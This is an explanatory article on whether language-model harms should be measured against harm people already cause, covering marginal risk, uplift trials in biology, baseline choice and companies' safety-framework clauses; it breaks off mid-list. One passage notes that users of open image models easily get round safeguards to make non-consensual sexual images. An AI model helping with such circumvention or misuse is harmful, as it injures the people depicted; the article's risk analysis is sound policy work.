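# Should the harms of language models be judged against the harm people already cause?

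## What does it mean to compare a model's harms with human-produced harms?

A language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a large amount of writing. People can use one to write propaganda, fraudulent letters or pornography, all of which people produced long before such programs existed. This overlap has led to a dispute in AI governance about how to count a model's harms. Some hold that a model's makers should answer only for the harm it adds to what people would have done anyway. Others reply that a tool that makes an old harm easier to cause can lead to more of it, and that the harm other people do does not excuse the model's makers.

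In February 2019, days after OpenAI declined to publish its GPT-2 model in full, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, summed up the sceptical view in a tweet that he marked as a joke and The Next Web reproduced. He observed that every new human might also generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" The comparison is hard to fault for single items, since a person can write a fraudulent letter just as a model can. But people who make it mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often used in arguments about another.

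### Outputs, actors and totals

The narrowest comparison is between individual texts. Researchers give people AI-written and human-written texts and measure which persuade more readers, draw more replies or pass more easily as genuine. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) collects several early tests of this kind. In one field experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable. In a separate experiment, propaganda articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns.

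Results like these show whether a model's text can substitute for a person's, but not how many texts people will send. A model's fraudulent letter may be as deceptive as a person's, and the number of letters sent could still double, or stay the same because fraudsters already had all the letters they needed.

A wider comparison takes one person or group and looks at what they can do with the model and without it. The difference is called uplift. Goldstein and colleagues worked through the cost side of it for a propagandist who needs *n* posts. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L<sub>h</sub>* the number of posts a worker can write in an hour, *L<sub>r</sub>* the number of AI drafts a worker can review in an hour, *p* the share of drafts good enough to use, and *c* the cost of generating one draft. Then:

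- cost without the model = *n* × *w* / *L<sub>h</sub>*
- cost with the model = (*n* / *p*) × (*c* + *w* / *L<sub>r</sub>*)

The second line divides by *p* because the worker reads an average of 1/*p* drafts to find one usable post. If *c* is close to zero, the model saves money whenever *L<sub>r</sub>* / *L<sub>h</sub>* is greater than 1/*p*. For example, if one draft in five is usable, the worker must read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. A hypothetical worker who earns $20 an hour and writes ten posts an hour costs $2 a post. If the same worker can review 100 drafts an hour and keeps a fifth of them, the cost falls to $1 a post.

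The uplift a model gives depends heavily on who uses it. In October 2019 a student at Harvard Medical School submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. This showed how one person could use a model to fake a crowd of citizens. A government that pays hundreds of writers can already do that without a model, so using one would mainly lower its wage bill.

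AI companies use the same idea in their safety policies, though mostly for risks involving weapons and cyberattacks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) quote several of these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Under its policy, Amazon considers whether a model would help people substantially more than published research and tools they already have, such as a search engine.

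Even a precise figure for uplift does not measure the amount of harm in society. A fraudster who can write twice as many letters may find no more victims, because banks block the payments or people grow warier. But the model may also draw in people who would never have tried fraud without it, and a study of existing fraudsters would miss them. The widest comparison is therefore between total harm in the world with the model and without it. Most of the dispute is about this comparison, which needs some definitions.

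### Baseline, counterfactual and marginal risk

Williams and colleagues define marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount of risk. As a formula:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline

The baseline is the situation chosen for comparison. It could be human performance on a task, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one, and the choice can change the answer. The term "marginal risk" has become more common in AI partly through a 2024 framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. "Marginal" here means additional, as in economics, not slight, so a model that made a rare crime common would carry a very large marginal risk.

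To find out what harm a model has caused, we have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the model had not been built, released or used. People often compare with the past instead, which is a mistake whenever something else is changing too. Fraud, for example, can rise because more people bank online, or fall because banks improve their checks, with no language model involved. The result can also depend on whether we assume the model was not built, not released or not used. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, holding one back may change little, but a world in which nobody had built such models might look quite different.

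Some policies set a much stricter test than positive marginal risk. Meta's policy, as Williams and colleagues quote it, treats a model as critical only if a given catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". A model that raised the chance of that catastrophe from 10% to 30% would have a marginal risk of 20 percentage points. It could still fall short of Meta's threshold, read literally, because the catastrophe might have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the wording.

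Williams and colleagues also think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their total probability. For an everyday crime such as fraud, marginal risk can be harder to measure, because police and banks can estimate how much fraud there is, but nobody can observe how much there would have been without language models.

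### A worked example

Suppose a country had 1,000 frauds a year before a certain model came out and 1,200 a year afterwards, and fraudsters used the model in 600 of those 1,200. Suppose also that without the model the number would have risen to 1,100 anyway, because more people had moved their savings online. All of the following statements are then true.

| Figure | How one gets it | Claim it supports |
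|---|---|---|
| 1,200 frauds | Count after the model | This is how much fraud victims, banks and police now face |
| Half are AI-made | 600 out of 1,200 | Fraudsters have taken up the model widely |
| A rise of 200 | 1,200 − 1,000 | Fraud is more common than it was |
| An addition of 100 | 1,200 − 1,100 | The model increased fraud |

Only the last row shows the marginal harm. A newspaper that reported "half of all fraud is now AI-made" would be right, but a reader who took this for the model's effect would overstate it sixfold. Someone who blamed the model for the whole rise since its release would overstate its effect twofold. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a small marginal harm as a small total harm. A company could truthfully announce that its model had added only about 9% to the number of frauds (100 on top of 1,100), but the police would still have 1,200 cases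 to investigate.

The example also separates displacement from addition. Without the model, people would have committed 1,100 frauds by older means. With it, they commit 600 by older means and 600 with the model's help. On balance, 500 of the AI-assisted frauds replaced others and 100 were additional. The victims of those 500 still lost their money, and whether the model's maker bears any responsibility towards them is a moral question that comparing the totals cannot settle.

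The calculation depends on an estimate that there would have been 1,100 cases without the model, so people who agree on every recorded figure can still disagree about how much fraud the model added. If fraud would have reached 1,200 cases without it, the model added none, and all 600 AI-made cases replaced fraud that would have happened anyway. If better bank security would have cut fraud to 900 cases, the model added 300, more than the entire visible rise.

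The comparison also depends on whether harm is measured by the number of frauds or by the money lost. Suppose the average loss is $1,000 in an ordinary fraud and $1,500 in an AI-made one, because the AI-made letters are more convincing. Total losses are then $1.5 million with the model and $1.1 million without it. The model increases the number of frauds by 9% but the losses by 36%.

Even the recorded figures for propaganda are poor. Goldstein and colleagues point out that researchers usually fall back on clicks and shares, which are weak evidence that opinions changed, and that some campaigns are never detected. Occasionally it is clear what would have happened without a campaign. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, neither of which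 would have taken place otherwise. The effects of most influence campaigns are harder to identify, and an election result has too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of one with confidence.

### The early dispute, 2019 to 2023

The argument developed around models far weaker than today's, when their misuse was mostly a forecast. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI argued that its results, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that fake content and disinformation campaigns were getting cheaper, without suggesting that any of these harms were new.

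Critics answered that propagandists were held back by the lack of a source that readers trusted, not by cost. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) made this argument, claiming that the supply of fake news already exceeded demand several times over. Its example was a group of Macedonian teenagers who caused a stir around the 2016 US election with websites that merely looked authentic. Their English was poor, and they stitched most of their stories together from other sites. On this view, even if a model writes well, more writing would add little to the total harm.

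Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, accepted that people could already write fake news and that governments already recruited thousands of them to post slanted comments. But he argued that automation would let groups without the money to recruit so many people run large campaigns, and would let states expand their existing ones. He assumed that influence grows with volume because people are swayed by how many others around them seem to hold a view. TechTalks had denied this, at least for news stories, and in early 2019 neither side had data on the effects of AI-written propaganda.

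Others compared language models with older technology. Hugh Zhang, writing in The Gradient's *OpenAI*, noted that society had come through thirty years of Photoshop relatively unscathed, and attributed this to everyone knowing that photographs can be faked. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, objected that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

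A second counterfactual is whether others could reproduce the model if OpenAI withheld it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost roughly $100,000. Withholding it would therefore delay access by perhaps a few months and keep it from small organisations, but a foreign government could pay to reproduce it. Howard could not decide whether OpenAI should have released the model.

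OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with a version of 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February and ending with the full 1.5 billion, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Meanwhile, students at two universities replicated the model, and one group published its version. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse. This was fair evidence that amateurs were not yet adding much harm with GPT-2, which still needed close human supervision to produce convincing messages. It was much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, whose work rarely shows up in public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged.

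Two years later, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed 21 risks in six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, and noted that several were neither new nor exclusive to language models. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and put disinformation and fraud among the anticipated ones. They were already reasoning about marginal risk, though they didn't use the term. They reported a prediction that hiring people to write disinformation would remain cheaper than using a model. They also noted that mass emails already cost almost nothing to send, so a model would help fraudsters mainly by making scams more personal or by keeping up a conversation with the victim.

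The human comparison also fits some harms on their list better than others. It fits deliberate misuse best, because a person with a harmful aim chooses between a model and older means. It fits badly where a model leaks private details from its training data, or where the harm is the environmental damage from running it.

The closest statement to LeCun's joke from this period is in a January 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop with 30 experts on AI and influence operations. All else being equal, they wrote, AI authorship does not in itself make a post less truthful or more destabilising than the same post from a person. They were discussing remedies, and argued that measures to slow the spread of false information in general are worth having whoever wrote it. They also expect language models to lower the cost of propaganda, attract new propagandists and do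 away with the copied-and-pasted text that often gives campaigns away. These claims are compatible because the first compares identical posts, while the forecast concerns how many posts there will be, who will send them and how many will go undetected.

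## Why compare with human-produced harm at all?

Estimating how much harm a model adds is harder than counting the harmful texts it writes. The reason to do it is mostly practical, because a government that doesn't compare a model's harm with the harm people already cause can restrict the model without reducing any harm.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from biosecurity. Gopal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the public internet. Someone who hears only about the model will blame it for a danger that existed without it.

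The comparison also helps identify the step at which a rule would work. The text of a fraudulent email often looks like ordinary marketing, and the dangerous part is the link or attachment. A rule against writing persuasive emails would hinder honest businesses, while a better filter would stop fraudulent emails whoever wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about disinformation, where they think running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs more than writing the posts. If so, distribution is what limits the harm a campaign can do, and restricting writing tools would not make distribution any harder.

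Restrictions also hurt legitimate users. The paper deals with open models, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot see what people do with it or take it back. But a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study its workings directly. Few of these users could build their own, since training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing at early 2024 prices. If fraudsters responded to a ban by going back to their older tools, the ban would deprive hospitals and researchers of these models without helping any victims.

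### Six steps from a threat to a verdict

Kapoor and colleagues borrow a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk in six steps. They apply it to two kinds of misuse, one of which is altering pictures of real people to make sexual images without their consent.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and the resources they have. Here they are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target people they know as well as public figures.
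2. Describe the existing risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping programs. A single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020, before the current image generators came out.
3. Describe the existing defences. Nobody could control the software, which ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. Social media platforms could remove the images, however, and a non-profit organisation called Stop NCII coordinated removals across platforms.
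4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can train an open image generator further on pictures of a particular person. Once somebody has shared the resulting model, other people need much less skill to use it than they would need with Photoshop. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily get round the safeguards. By early 2024 people had made vast numbers of images in this way, and there were identifiable victims.
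5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Authorities and platforms can still act against models tailored to this purpose and against the images, though laws may achieve little on anonymous or encrypted channels.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Safeguards in future models would do nothing about the copies people already have, and moderation on large platforms may push the images onto smaller ones.

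The team judged that open models posed a considerable marginal risk with no easy defence, even though people had been making such images for years. For the other misuse, automated searches for security flaws in software, it judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools, the team knew of no case in which they had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. That judgement, from February 2024, depends on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools and on stronger models not changing the balance between attackers and defenders, so it does not automatically apply to later models.

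The team also used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse: phishing emails tailored to their recipients, other cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered every step. Hazell's study of phishing did not examine whether AI-written emails would get past existing email filters. Musser's study of disinformation gave evidence of lower writing costs, but none on whether there was demand for more propaganda. The study of biological weapons, by Gopal and colleagues, made no comparison with information on the internet.

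Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Such a study cannot show, on its own, that open models have increased the harm. Because the team chose one study for each misuse and scored the studies itself, its survey is good evidence that gaps existed, but not of how common they were.

Some readers took "marginal" to mean slight. One doubted that victims would agree the risks were low, and mentioned a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief. The team replied that it was comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology such as the internet, and had not called the risk low. It agreed that people should assess the risk in advance.

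The framework does not settle whether to release a model. The team acknowledges that the framework has no method for weighing a model's benefits against its marginal risk, and that it covers only the kinds of misuse people have already thought of. An analyst can use it to spot a pointless restriction, but needs another way to decide whether a model that adds some harm is worth having.

### Measuring what a model adds

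The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who may use the model, give everyone the same task and compare the two groups' average results.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or more able than people who do not. Random groups should be similar on average, so a difference too large to be a coincidence is probably due to the model.

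Researchers cannot ask volunteers to defraud real victims or build a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Much of this work concerns biology. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had the same four-hour lesson in using language models before the trial. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

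Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The measured uplift of −1.4 percentage points is well within what chance could produce. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

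Models made a much larger difference to computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that language models raised novices' accuracy on hard biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Only ten people answered the written questions, each alternating between working with and without models, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

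Both findings can be right, because answering questions about a laboratory procedure is different from carrying it out, and manual skill may be what limits people in the laboratory. Completed work is usually better evidence than answers to questions, because it is closer to the harm people worry about.

### Which people to compare with

How much difference models seem to make depends on the comparison group. On a virology test used by Zhang and colleagues, novices without models scored 5.1%, novices with models 27.7% and experts without models 22.2%. The models look transformative when novices using them are compared with novices without them, but only moderately useful when the comparison is with experts. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher than novices with models, at 32.5% against 25.3%.

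Suppose 2% of people reply to an amateur's fraudulent letter, 6% to a model's and 8% to a professional's. An amateur who used the model's letters would get three times as many replies, but a gang of professionals would get fewer if it used them unchanged. A company that compared the model only with professionals could report that it was no better than existing fraudsters and overlook how much it helps beginners, while a comparison only with amateurs would exaggerate how much it helps the gang. The model should be compared with the people who might use it, who may fall into several groups.

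Leaving out the comparison group can change the verdict as well. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some using a model and others only a search engine. Specialists who didn't know which plans were model-assisted sometimes rated the instructions in those plans as equal to an expert's. That result alone would suggest that the model was dangerous, but the team confirmed a material improvement over the search-engine group only for radiological weapons. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which develops models and has a stake in the answer, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

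Even a suitable group can mislead if its members work under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues gave the experts in their study 15 to 30 minutes for each question but designed the study to give novices ample time, so some of the novices' lead may have come from the extra time. The experts could consult anything except language models and colleagues, although in practice an expert would probably ask a colleague. Most of the people answering written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, but perhaps also little reason to persist, whereas a fraudster who gives up earns nothing.

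Readers can allow for such differences only if researchers report them, and researchers often do not. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports on 101 tests for models that interpret images and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) adds that the people in such comparisons are often those who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators. When a company announces that its model has reached human level, it may be comparing the model only with people like these.

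*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state how much participants know about the subject and about using AI, record how much effort they make, and check whether anyone in the group without a model used one anyway. Researchers should also score both groups by the same rules, with graders who do not know who had the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks companies to disclose any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took. A company with no human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score.

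### Is a stricter standard for machines unfair?

Some people defend the human comparison on grounds of fairness. They say it would be a double standard to tolerate a pamphlet written by a person but object to the same pamphlet from a model. Goldstein and colleagues similarly remark that AI authorship does not in itself make a post more harmful. Holding models to a stricter standard can also do harm. If human advisers at a bank give bad advice in 3% of cases and a model does so in 2%, a regulator who rejects the model because 2% is too high leaves customers with the human advisers, who give bad advice more often.

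This reasoning works well when a model does a job that people would otherwise do. It works less well for propaganda or fraud, where the model's output may add to what people produce. Holding models to the same standard as people would also sometimes be strict. The law forbids people to commit fraud or knowingly help a fraudster, so the same standard would not allow a model to write fraudulent letters on request.

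Another reply is that one model acts at a scale no person does. Imagine 1,000 advisers who each get 1% of questions wrong, but not the same questions. A doubtful customer can ask a second adviser, who will probably get it right. If all 1,000 rely on the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion is of little use. The second case is more dangerous even though the average error rate is 1% in both.

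Kapoor and colleagues call this dependence on a single model "monoculture". They compare it with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that created enormous security risks because so many computers used processors from the same designers. They present failures shared across many uses of a language model as a conjecture, not a measured result. Scale also has an advantage, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 human advisers. This advantage largely disappears with an open model, since people can keep using the old copy.

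Scale is a good reason not to rely on comparisons between single texts, but it isn't a reason to avoid comparing total harm with and without the model, because the totals already include the effects of scale.

Another difference is that the threat of prison or a lawsuit restrains people but not models. Societies tolerate some risk from individuals partly because of that threat. Courts can still punish the person who used a model, and may be able to hold its maker liable, so the difference matters most when the user is anonymous or lives abroad. Kapoor and colleagues note that nobody has clearly settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety. The case for stricter precautions is stronger when nobody is likely to answer for a harm afterward.

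### Missing evidence and the burden of proof

Defenders of a model sometimes argue that nobody has shown that it adds any harm. The strength of this argument depends on how thoroughly the question has been studied. If there has been no study, the lack of evidence is almost no reason to believe the model adds no harm, and a small study that finds none may not be a much better reason.

Hong and colleagues designed their laboratory trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial was much less likely than intended to detect a real effect. The team calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

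One can work out how far such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thought beforehand that the models either doubled the odds of success or had no effect, and that the two were equally likely. Suppose also that the test would give a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of finding nothing is then 64% if the models doubled the odds and 95% if they had no effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a doubling after the trial is:

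0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

The trial should lower this person's estimate only from 50% to 40%. With the 90% power the team had aimed for, the same finding would have lowered it to about 10%. The trial provides stronger evidence against very large effects. When the team pooled the results of all five tasks, it estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and an effect larger than 2.6 times looked improbable.

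Researchers disagree about who should have to supply the missing evidence. Kapoor and colleagues say policymakers should consider further restrictions once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk, which puts the burden on those who want to restrict a model. Zhang and colleagues put the burden on governments and developers, concluding that they must either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or introduce much stronger safeguards before making the models widely available.

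Waiting for proof is especially difficult in AI because models change faster than researchers can test them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the reflections of a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, during which four new leading models came out. Companies could once rule out danger more quickly by showing that a model did worse than experts on written biology tests, but models now beat experts on most of these tests. The researcher therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards, but not if nobody can reverse the release.

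This suggests that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it. It seems reasonable to ask a developer for evidence of safety before it publishes the weights of a model that might help someone start a pandemic. If people use a company's own chatbot for fraud or propaganda, the company can change the service as evidence comes in, so it is fairer to expect those who want a restriction to show some added harm.

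But they may not be able to do so without the company's help. The company has the records of how people use its chatbot, and researchers do not always publish their studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies, only one of whom was at an AI company. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. A company that keeps such evidence to itself is in a poor position to argue that nobody has proved any harm. The developer of an open model may have no usage records to share, in which case the evidence has to come from outside researchers. Kapoor and colleagues ask governments to fund this research and keep it independent of the developers' interests.

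## Which baseline is the right one once AI is everywhere?

The comparison group in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could use the internet but no AI tools. Outside a laboratory, few people who want help with fraud or propaganda still lack AI tools. If one chatbot refuses, they can try another or download an open model. A company about to release a model has to decide what to compare it with, and that choice can determine the result.

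Suppose 1,000 amateurs attempt a complicated online fraud. Without AI, 20 would succeed. That number would rise to 30 with the best models of 2023, 75 with a company's previous model, 80 with a competitor's current model, and 82 with the company's new model.

| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 20 | 62 |
| The world of 2023 | 30 | 52 |
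| The company's previous model | 75 | 7 |
| A competitor's current model | 80 | 2 |

The new model quadruples the number of successful frauds compared with the human baseline and raises it by 2.5% compared with the competitor's model. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how far AI of this quality has changed what amateurs can do, while the second measures what this one release would change, provided the amateurs would otherwise use the competitor's model.

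The other two baselines have narrower uses. A company can compare a model with its predecessor to check whether its existing safeguards are still strong enough. Williams and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute made such a comparison in 2024, between an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the earlier version. But a small difference doesn't show that the new model is safe if the previous one was already dangerous. An earlier date gives a baseline that stays fixed, though the choice of year matters. For spam, the world of 2023 is a poor stand-in for people without AI, because people already had chatbots that wrote fluent emails.

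### How small increases add up

Chen and Alaga analysed the choice between pre-AI and post-AI baselines in a 2025 paper that appears under two titles, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. They worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each model may then look safe compared with the last one while the total danger grows to an unacceptable level.

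The arithmetic is that of compound interest. Suppose each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, and call the risk at the start *R*<sub>0</sub>. Then:

risk after *n* releases = *R*<sub>0</sub> × 1.05<sup>*n*</sup>

After ten releases the risk is 1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63 times its starting level, though no release added more than 5%. After fifteen it has more than doubled. A rule against adding more than 10% to the current risk would allow every one of these models. A rule that total risk must stay within 25% of the starting level would block the fifth, which would take the risk to about 28% above that level. The company that made the fifth model could fairly complain that it had added no more, in percentage terms, than each of the four before it. A fixed limit therefore needs some way of dividing the permitted risk among companies, or the earlier releases will use it up and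 later companies will be blocked.

Increases this small are also very hard to detect. Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success, so a trial of that size would usually miss a rise of 5%. Ten companies could each truthfully report that a careful study had found no increase over the previous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks developers to identify at least the "substantial" increases in marginal risk, which it defines as greater than detectable. If each company used the latest model as its baseline, none of the ten releases would count as a substantial increase. The recommendations do rule out comparison with every other available model, on the grounds that dangerous models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread. They suggest comparing a model with standard tools such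 as internet searches.

The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. A model that replaces an equally dangerous one adds no risk, and risk can fall between releases as defences improve. But the calculation does show that a series of favourable assessments cannot establish that the total risk is acceptable, so somebody has to estimate the total as well.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that established risk management in other industries usually considers the severity and likelihood of harm, and distinguishes the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them. Many AI organisations instead rely on marginal risk, and they measure it from different baselines. The review warns that total risk could then rise across the industry undetected.

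The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recognised this problem in a 2025 report and called it "risk creep". Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the Forum saw drawbacks in a baseline fixed at, say, 2023, because dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI and a company that kept to the old standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. The Forum did not choose between the two approaches.

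### What companies have promised

Several companies have written comparisons with competitors into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the most serious risks. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues examined these frameworks in a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. Thirteen organisations had published a framework, and at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

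| Company | Framework | How other models come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
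| Meta | February 2025 | It treats a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic's exception widened between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it could do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the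 overall danger and to press the US government to act.

That clause is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the clause does not appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026. Anthropic now has less need of an exception because it promises less. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Comparison with competitors, previously grounds for an exception, is now part of the policy's reasoning. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

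In exchange, Anthropic has agreed to disclose some of its reasoning about risk. It must say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it believes the risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how that affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. When its small share is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. These rules make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they set no level of total risk at which Anthropic would have to stop.

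Anthropic still uses a fixed baseline for at least one of its thresholds, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release cannot move the threshold.

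OpenAI attaches more conditions to its exception. Its *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, requires the company to rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the other developer, but it could meet this condition with much weaker safeguards. If a rival's filters stopped 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could go down to 15% and still be more protective. Most of the protection therefore depends on how the company judges overall risk.

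The clause may not last much longer. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new framework was coming. OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted a sentence from its safety framework that made its adoption of safety protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. It kept the view that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the new version a lower score for defining how much risk is tolerable, partly because it lets the company justify a release by comparing itself with competitors.

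### The case for a moving baseline

The argument behind these clauses is that a safeguard has drawbacks even when it prevents no harm. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests a day from fraudsters and, by mistake, 5,000 from honest users. If every fraudster gets the same help from another model within minutes, the filter prevents no fraud but still blocks the honest users. Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

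Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument suits any company that would rather not pause. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason to have outsiders check it. Williams and colleagues note that companies may fear losing business to less careful rivals, though none of the frameworks openly gives this as a reason.

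Whether lowering a safeguard would raise the risk of misuse depends on what the people it stops would do instead. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for the risk to stay the same, assuming a competitor's model is equally capable.

- Awareness: people with harmful aims know that the competitor's less protected model exists and can help them.
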